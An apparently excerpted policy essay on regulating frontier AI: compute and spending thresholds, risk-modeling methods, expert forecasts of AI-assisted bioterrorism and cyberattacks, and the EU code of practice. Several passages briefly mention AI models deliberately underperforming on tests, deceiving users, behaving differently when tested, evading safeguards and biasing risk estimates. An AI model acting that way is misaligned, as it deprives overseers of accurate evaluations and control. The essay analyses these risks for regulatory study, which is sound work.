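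Ebers argues that a risk-based approach is hard to reconcile with fundamental rights because violating a right is not a matter of degree. Yet Ebers also wants the Commission to weigh the harms of AI against its economic and social benefits, which would make it easier to trade someone's rights for a general gain.

Ebers believes the Commission can fix most of this, because it can issue guidelines and amend Annex III without a new law. The 2026 amendments dealt with a different complaint, that companies had to satisfy overlapping laws. Legislators moved AI in machinery, one of Ebers's examples, largely out of the Act and into the machinery regulation. They also told the Commission to limit the Act's requirements for other products where existing law gives equal protection.

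### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models that work differently from the tiers. Some duties apply to all such models, and more apply to those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities on a par with those of the best models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act sets a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used in training. According to *Article 51, EU AI Act*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication.

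As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter (a number that the model learns) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 50 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × 50 billion × 15 trillion = 4.5 × 10^24 operations

That is a little under half the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

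The threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is an imperfect indicator of what the model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a new method achieved the abilities of the 200-billion-parameter model with a third of the computation, the new model would need only 6 × 10^24 operations and would fall below the threshold.

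The threshold also excludes computation at run time, because it counts only operations used in training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from the 50-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. If the model first reasons through a problem for 500,000 tokens, it uses about a thousand times as many. Models designed to reason this way often do much better at mathematics and programming.

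A small model can also be dangerous if it is good at a harmful task. Ebers cites research suggesting that models below the threshold can be just as risky as larger ones, and adds that risk also depends on the application and the quality of the training. Ebers also reports that the threshold was a political compromise, because France and Germany lobbied to keep it high enough to spare two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

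More fundamentally, Ebers argues that systemic risk is not risk in the Act's own sense, because it is defined by the effect on the EU market or society, without regard to how probable a particular harm is. That is a fair reading, but American security rules for federal computers and power companies also left out likelihood at the sorting stage, and regulators still called them risk-based. A bigger problem is that high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models of the day, while the threshold is fixed at 10^25. As the best models improve, the threshold will cover more and more models that are well behind them.

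The Act partly answers these criticisms. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission must also update the threshold, or add other indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. But each of these remedies requires someone to judge what a model can do, and the threshold was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary in most cases.

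Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of compute thresholds but set out the case for them in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A threshold is easy to define and verify, so companies know whether the rules apply to them. It applies before anyone has used the model, which matters if the harm could be irreversible. It also exempts the developers of smaller models. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and it need not predict which of them will cause harm.

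The EU's compute threshold covers only general-purpose models, so a model that predicts rainfall would not count, however much computation went into it. One of Wang and colleagues' criticisms, that a compute threshold could catch harmless uses of large computers such as climate modelling, therefore does not apply to the EU.

### Thresholds in American states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. No research had found that models above the threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

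Critics expected computing to get cheaper, so that ordinary models would soon exceed the bill's computing threshold. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computation must have cost more than $100 million. This exempts cheap models, but some of them may be models the bill should cover. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $25 million, a new model could use as much computation as an older one, be more capable because of better methods, and still be exempt.

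The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also find that training computation is getting harder to count. Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, and the law would have to specify whether that computation counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some computation happens twice. A model might one day keep learning while people use it, in which case its training would never end. Regulators could settle each of these questions, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but different states might settle them differently, and developers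 would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

The next California law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold and specified that later rounds of training count towards it. It also reserved its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature tried to deal with small models in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. This would cover a small copy of a large model but not a small model built independently.

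Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the law uses imperfect proxies all the time. Electricity regulators, for example, classed power plants as critical by their capacity in megawatts. But a megawatt means the same thing every year, while what a developer can achieve with 10^26 operations keeps changing.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of their models or the uses of those models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal leaves open what those developers would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

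Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep changing their models and one failure can spread to everything a developer runs. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its management fails, so much financial regulation applies to the bank as a whole.

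Some dangers do not come from any one model. A spy might steal an important training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a powerful model that can carry out long tasks but lacks secret biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Assessing each model separately could miss what someone might do with both.

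Regulating the developer also makes it less important to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a law that requires a report on every new model has to specify which of these changes make a model new. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on everything it has. A company also could not escape the rules by failing to look for dangerous abilities, as it might if the rules applied only to models known to have them.

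But spending is also a proxy, with some of the same weaknesses as computation. If training gets cheaper, a company with a modest budget could build a dangerous model. A regulator would also have to decide which spending counts, since a developer might use the same data centre to train new models at night and answer customers' questions during the day. A developer might also split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

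Four invented cases show how the thresholds differ:

| Case | Over 10^25 operations (EU) | Over 10^26 operations (California) | Over $1 billion a year (Ball and Ramakrishnan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant developer's largest model, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same developer's small model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations but able to reason for hours | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
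| An office assistant trained with 3 × 10^25 operations by a company that spends $200 million a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A start-up's model with expert knowledge of viruses, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations for a few million dollars | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposal's advantage is clearest for the giant developer's small model. None of the thresholds covers the start-up, although the Commission could designate the start-up's model if it learned of the model in time. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from developers behind the frontier. They write that if many people could build such models, strict limits on possessing them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and they argue that the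 largest developers would still need special rules because the newest dangers would probably appear in their models first.

### Regulating uses and the chain of risk

Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft Research, draw almost the opposite lesson from the failings of compute thresholds. A recipe service should warn people about allergies, and a ranking tool should treat applicants fairly. The two share little except technical properties of the model, such as its size, which are unrelated to either concern. Rules for the model are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper recommends that regulators generally focus on applications and their consequences.

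It also warns that companies will work around rules that name a technology. For example, EU law on genetically modified crops applied to plants altered with a particular technique for recombining DNA, so some seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, a method that could also produce profitable new traits and may be at least as risky.

For harms as serious as a biological attack, Wang and colleagues propose examining every step that leads to the harm, whether or not AI is involved. An attacker has to form the intention, find a suitable organism, obtain its genetic sequence, turn that sequence into something living, then grow, test and release it. Several of these steps depend on other people. Companies that make DNA can screen their orders, governments can license researchers who handle dangerous organisms, and laboratories can control who gets in.

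A regulator would identify the obstacles at each step, find out which existing rules rely on them, and ask whether AI weakens those obstacles. A model that reads the scientific literature and designs experiments removes much of the need for expertise. It does not supply a laboratory or the materials, though it might suggest ingredients that nobody controls. AI therefore undermines rules that depend on keeping knowledge scarce more than rules that depend on controlling materials. This approach would cover the start-up's model that all the thresholds missed, because the attacker would still have to buy DNA. It offers less protection against a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory and involves few suppliers who could refuse an order.

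One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's two objections to relying on rules for uses is the burden they impose. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions about access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. It defined those decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. This is a good argument against how HB 1709 was drafted, but a narrower law could cover only the ranking and rejection of applicants.

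Their other objection is harder to answer. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users will seldom be able to detect this, let alone correct it, and it may deceive them too. A rule that made the recipe service responsible would therefore achieve nothing.

Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when rules for uses are impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They suggest that catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models could meet the first condition, because it may be too late to act once the harm has happened. They also want the risk to be "evidence-based", but acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to assign a precise probability to catastrophes with little or no precedent. A regulator who applied their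 test would have to decide how much evidence of such a risk is enough.

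## Can the risk of a frontier model be estimated?

A regulator can't decide how much evidence of a catastrophic risk is enough unless somebody can assess the risk. Some critics think nobody can do this for the newest AI. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that risk management presumes "knowledge of outcomes that is just not available". Howell accepts that it probably works for older AI programs, which engineers built from explicit rules, but argues that it works less well for generative models, whose output varies endlessly and whose users belong to societies that nobody fully understands.

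*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) similarly criticizes the Act's definition of risk for assuming that people can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them. Fry also thinks that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty more than risk. Parker had already said much the same about computer crime.

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the harmful outcomes.
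2. Few of the serious ones have happened, so there is little record of losses.
3. The capabilities of AI models change faster than such records accumulate.
4. The worst outcomes would happen once or never, so nobody could check an estimate of how often they happen.

If all four are true of a particular harm, any estimate of its probability is a guess. But they are truer of some harms than of others, and there is a reply to each of the four.

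### Replies to the four premises

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains the first premise by comparing AI with medicines. A new drug might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it does to patients, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts may not know how often a harm would occur or even what it would be. They may also assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen. The paper, following the writer Nassim Taleb, calls this the Lucretius problem.

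An incomplete list of harms is still useful. If the estimates for the listed harms are sound, their total is a minimum for the risk. That total can be high enough to justify holding a model back, but a low total does not show that the model is safe, because it leaves out the missing harms.

The second premise is weaker for crimes that people already commit without AI. Analysts can start with the number of frauds or ransomware attacks before criminals used AI, then estimate how much AI adds. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, expect attackers to use AI so routinely that few attacks without it will be left for comparison.

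Analysts can deal with rapid change, the third premise, by estimating the risk from a level of ability instead of from a named model. An estimate of what would happen if an AI passed a certain test remains usable even if one passes it five years earlier than expected. The estimate will still go out of date if criminals, police or security teams change their methods in the meantime.

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the risk of disasters that seldom or never happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. Engineers can observe the smaller events even if no reactor has ever melted down. Jackson and colleagues caution that this method assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail, which suits a reactor better than a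 language model with thousands of uses. The method could still help with AI where the steps leading to a disaster are observable. For example, a researcher can test whether a beginner with an AI model succeeds at a laboratory task, but can't measure how many terrorists will want to try it next year.

### Capability thresholds

Most developers of frontier models use capability thresholds instead of estimating the risk. These are levels of dangerous ability at which developers promise to add safeguards. For example, a developer might decide to secure its model's weights more tightly and block more requests if the model can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. The developer can test for that ability before release without estimating how many people would misuse it.

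*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that a developer who leaves out probability cannot say how much safer its safeguards make people. The same ability can also be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets are protected.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. All three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that none of the policies included a process for estimating probabilities or stated how much residual risk was acceptable, and that the policies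 made little or no allowance for dangers nobody had thought of.

Collman and colleagues also object that developers treat test results as facts about a model. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Users may later get more out of it, and a capable model might deliberately do badly. Collman and colleagues quote the developers' policies and insert the words they think are missing. For instance, Google DeepMind wrote about models that pose severe risks, and they changed this to models that "we assess to" pose severe risks.

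Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that failing to understand a danger is no evidence that it is small.

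Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical risk estimates, even guesses, as NASA does for catastrophic failures. Outsiders could then see what a developer believes and criticise it. But Collman and colleagues also ask for the estimates to be "well-calibrated", including those for unknown dangers. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 1 per cent chance happen about one time in a hundred. Nobody can check that for a catastrophe that happens once or never, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer's estimate was right.

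Howell and the MIRI researchers agree that developers and regulators know too little about what could go wrong, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and favours rules for particular uses, redress for victims, and insurance. Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its benefits, and they expect an honest estimate to show that current development is reckless. They disagree mainly about how bad the worst outcomes could be and whether anyone could recover from them, and uncertainty alone does not settle either question. Insurance also requires a risk estimate, because insurers have to set premiums.

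### Multiplying the steps from an attacker to a harm

Analysts who do want a number often use a scenario model. They describe one way in which a model could contribute to harm, divide it into steps, estimate each step and multiply. Suppose criminal gangs might use a new model to attack small water companies. An analyst estimates that:

- 50 gangs would try;
- each would make four attempts a year;
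- 5 per cent of the attempts would succeed;
- each success would cost $1 million.

That makes ten successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year. If the analyst is fairly sure of each figure only to within a factor of three, there might be 17 gangs or 150, and a successful attack might cost $330,000 or $3 million. The uncertainty of the total depends on whether the errors in the four figures are related.

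When a risk estimate is the product of four estimates, each wrong by a factor of three, the total error depends on whether the individual errors are independent. If they are, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Independent errors of equal size combine according to the square root of their number, so four count as two, and the total is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If all four errors point the same way, the total is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

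| How the errors relate | Uncertainty either way | Range of yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 times | $1.1 million to $90 million |
| All in the same direction | 81 times | $120,000 to $810 million |

The errors in a risk estimate could quite plausibly all be in the same direction. An analyst who underestimates the model's ability will probably also underestimate how many gangs will use it, how many attempts they will make, how many attempts will succeed and how much damage each success will do.

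The connection between the errors also changes the average loss. If "fairly sure" means 90 per cent confident, and the errors follow a bell curve on this multiplying scale, the same four estimates give an expected loss of about $24 million when the errors are independent and about $350 million when they are fully shared. Both are above the original estimate of $10 million because that estimate can be too low by many more dollars than it can be too high.

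Even so, some decisions are easy. A safeguard that costs $500,000 a year and halves the damage is worth buying at any estimate in the narrower range, but across the wider range it might save much more than it costs or less than it costs.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a model of this kind to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Its six parameters cover how many people have relevant training, how many of those could make a virus, whether the authorities would stop them, how many would try, whether the virus would spread widely, and how many people it would kill. Righetti drew the values from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a survey.

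Righetti put the probability of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year if attackers had no help from AI, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4. The range extends from the estimate by a factor of seven to ten in each direction, much like the range in the four-step example with independent errors. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped attackers to plan. Without new safeguards, the estimate rose to 1.0 per cent, with a range from 0.15 to 13. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it.

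The estimates with and without AI use the same figures for the number of trained people and the chance that an outbreak spreads. If one of those figures is three times too high, both estimates are three times too high, and the ratio between them stays the same. Righetti's sevenfold increase is therefore less sensitive to some errors than either probability, and the overlap between the two ranges does not show that AI might make no difference. The increase still depends on how many graduates AI helps and how many of them would attack.

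### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer even when every average is right. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an analyst thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. An attacker using it will get through each step 80 per cent of the time if it is good and 20 per cent of the time if it is bad, so the average for each step is 50 per cent. Multiplying the four averages gives the attack a 6 per cent chance of success. The correct figure is about 21 per cent, because the attack has a 41 per cent chance if the model is good and almost none if it is bad.

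But a model that is good at one step will probably be good at the others. The attack succeeds 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴) if the model is good and almost never if it is bad. The average of those two cases is 21 per cent, more than three times the first answer.

A Bayesian network records such connections. The analyst draws each uncertain fact as a point, with arrows to the facts it influences. In the example, arrows run from the model's hacking ability to all four steps. The analyst can also update the network with new evidence. If tests showed for certain that the model was good at hacking, the estimate would rise from 21 to 41 per cent.

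Jackson, Raman and colleagues have proposed using such networks, with defenders' precautions among the points, to decide when an AI-assisted cyberattack becomes too likely to tolerate. They acknowledge that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, and that the number of estimates needed grows very fast with the number of influences on an outcome. With ten yes-or-no influences, someone has to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

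### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, built nine scenario models of cyberattacks, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on governments. Following the general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they traced the path from a danger to a harm and asked experts for estimates where data were missing. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

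The team first estimated the damage without AI, using crime statistics, company reports and past cases. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems from two tests of hacking ability. Because the estimates depend on the test problems, the team can reuse them when a better AI comes out.

Human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then estimated again. Each person had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

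In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for fraudulent emails. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method, because the experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average.

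The team used the ransomware scenario to compare the human experts with the simulated ones. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower, a gap of about threefold. Because several gaps in the same direction multiply, as in the water company example, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ more than tenfold.

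The human experts had problems too. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answers for easy and hard test problems. Some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, while others did not.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and did not model how defenders would respond, and either choice could make the estimates too high. They also left out entirely new kinds of attack and did not separately model rare, enormous losses, which could make the estimates too low. Still, readers who disagree with an estimate can see which of the four factors they dispute. This was also the main attraction of FAIR, the method that breaks a company's security losses into parts.

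### Expert forecasts of epidemics, and a trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that an AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

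The experts' median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA manufacturers to screen their customers and orders. These estimates are more useful to a legislator than the 0.3 per cent because they suggest that such precautions could prevent most of the extra risk.

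Most participants did not expect an AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Although they misjudged the date, their forecast of what would follow might still be right. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk for 2028 should have risen about fivefold.

A later study by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that. In it, 77 forecasters predicted the results of a trial before they came out. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran the trial with 153 beginners, who spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025.

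| Share of beginners completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to conclude much about virologists.

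The trial's percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the result does not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. Newer models are also more capable than the ones it tested. But the trial shows that an AI can match virologists on a test without making a beginner noticeably better in a laboratory.

The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier panel's starting figure, although o3 had passed the virology test by then. This suggests that the fivefold increase estimated by the earlier panel is not a stable finding. It does not prove that those experts were wrong about the effect of passing the test, because the panels and definitions differed.

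The median hides much larger disagreements. A quarter of the 77 gave 0.005 per cent or less (at most once in 20,000 years), and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent and the range became much narrower. However, they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the narrower range may not mean that their estimates had become more accurate.

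Experts can also share a bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a danger because of a recent, widely reported failure. If everyone on a panel has read the same news, a larger panel would not correct the error.

### Asking insurers about disasters that have not happened

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to reduce the number of dangers that nobody has thought of. One group writes detailed stories of possible AI disasters. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions another story.

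The American government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction, so each insurer could work out which of its customers would be affected. The government asked only about losses, but Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for the probability, which is harder to estimate because no map or list of customers contains it.

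The argument for the proposal uses a mathematical model, which calculates the expected loss from each type of disaster in the same way as annual loss expectancy. An analyst who does not write stories about possible disasters will think of only some of them and so underestimate the total loss. If the disasters in the stories have an expected cost of $100 million a year, and the analyst would have allowed for $30 million of that without the stories, the estimate is $70 million too low.

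That result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that the errors cancel out. If underwriters all overestimate vivid disasters, more stories will make the total less accurate. The proposal therefore answers the first premise of the argument from uncertainty, that nobody can list the outcomes, better than it answers the fourth, that nobody can check the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that the total omits disasters nobody has imagined, and that people who have written many stories may become overconfident that they have covered everything.

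### Risks with data and risks without

How well these methods work depends largely on the harm:

| Harm | Past losses | What researchers can test | What they still have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by email | Very many | Whether people fall for messages written by AI | How quickly criminals and defenders will adapt |
| Common ransomware attacks | Many, though victims conceal some | Whether an AI can find and use software flaws | How many more attackers AI will attract |
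| An epidemic that terrorists cause | Very few attacks of any kind | Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory | How many people would try, and how far a virus would spread |
| Loss of control over AI | No catastrophe | Whether a model deceives people or evades safeguards in tests | Whether it would behave the same way outside tests, and what would follow |

The four premises are weakest for fraud, because a bank can check its forecast within months, as can the retailer with 300 frauds a year. An increase in fraud may come from something other than AI, but the bank can still budget for it. Ransomware risk is harder to estimate because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet, but there are enough cases to show whether an estimate is wildly wrong.

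Researchers can measure some of the steps toward a deliberate epidemic but have to guess the others. More trials like Active Site's would narrow the range of estimates for a beginner's chance of success, but not for the number of people who want to start an epidemic.

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. All four premises apply to a catastrophe of this kind. Unlike a virus, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A good result could therefore mean that the model is safe or only that it behaves safely during tests. Researchers can still learn from failed tests, because a model that evades its safeguards in a laboratory is capable of evading them. Such a failure is enough to justify more precautions, but it does not give the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

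A single figure for a frontier model's total risk would have to combine all these harms. If the least measurable harm could cause large enough losses, uncertainty about it would dominate the total. A bank can use an estimate that AI will increase email fraud by 20 per cent, but not a total that combines that estimate with a guess about human extinction.

### What a 2026 workshop found unsolved

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use "state of the art" methods to estimate and model systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Several of the paper's authors, including Murray, build risk models themselves, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

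The workshop's participants had no objective test for how many scenarios a risk estimate should cover, even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attacks. They thought that many current estimates might be minimums. Such estimates can help a developer compare two safeguards, but are less suited to showing that a model is safe enough to release.

The steps in a scenario may also depend on one another. A risk model with five uncertain factors has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. But estimating every connection would require more guesses, which might add more uncertainty than they removed. The workshop participants therefore saw a good case for simpler models.

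Most risk models also describe a single moment, but defenders repair flaws, attackers change their methods and developers release new AI, sometimes within the period the estimate covers. Participants generally wanted analysts to update a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates. They suggested recording each assumption and the evidence for it, so that analysts could see which assumptions a new event had overturned. They also worried that too few people were doing this work to keep up.

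Simulated experts might relieve the shortage, and some participants were keen to find out whether such simulations are reliable. Jackson and colleagues warn that the approach is partly circular, since AI would be estimating the dangers of AI. A more capable model might deliberately bias its answers.

The workshop did not solve the problem of how to check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. A trial like Active Site's can test the estimate for one step, and an analyst can vary each figure to see whether the conclusion changes.

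They also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. If the models give different estimates of the damage but the same safeguard comes out best in all of them, a developer has a better reason to choose it. Combining the estimates into one probability is harder to justify. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, because they can check predictions against the actual weather every day. Nobody has a comparable record for models of AI catastrophe, so the weights would also depend on judgement.

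## Who decides how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable

Even if every expert agreed that releasing a new model would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by one in ten thousand, some people would accept the extra risk for faster medical research and others would refuse it whatever the benefits. Somebody has to set a risk acceptance criterion, and the choice depends on values as well as evidence. Legislators in the EU and three American states have mostly left this choice to the developers of frontier models.

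### The EU's duties and its code of practice

Under the AI Act, the duties of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk include notifying the European Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. For high-risk systems such as hiring software, Article 9(5) requires a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't define an acceptable level.

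The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55(2), as reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page, requires a developer that doesn't follow the code to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires each signatory to write a safety framework and carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Every developer must consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

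For each danger, the developer defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the tier the model has reached. A developer might set one tier for a model that saves a trained biologist some time and a higher one for a model that guides a beginner through the whole process. It then explains how it will use the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It also adds a safety margin, because tests may not bring out everything the model can do and users may get around the safeguards. The developer may not go ahead with the model until the risk is acceptable by these criteria.

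Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm, but they can do so in words. The code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a grid entry of "unlikely" and "high". A developer can therefore comply using the kind of risk matrix that Cox criticised.

The Commission's AI Office checks the results. It receives the full framework, and by the release date it should have a report on the model. The report gives a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, and one that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Commission could object that a developer's criteria are not "appropriate", the code's word, but neither the Act nor the code gives a number to compare them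 with. The independent experts who led the drafting also thought the office had far too few staff, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. RiskTemplate's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

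### California, New York and Illinois

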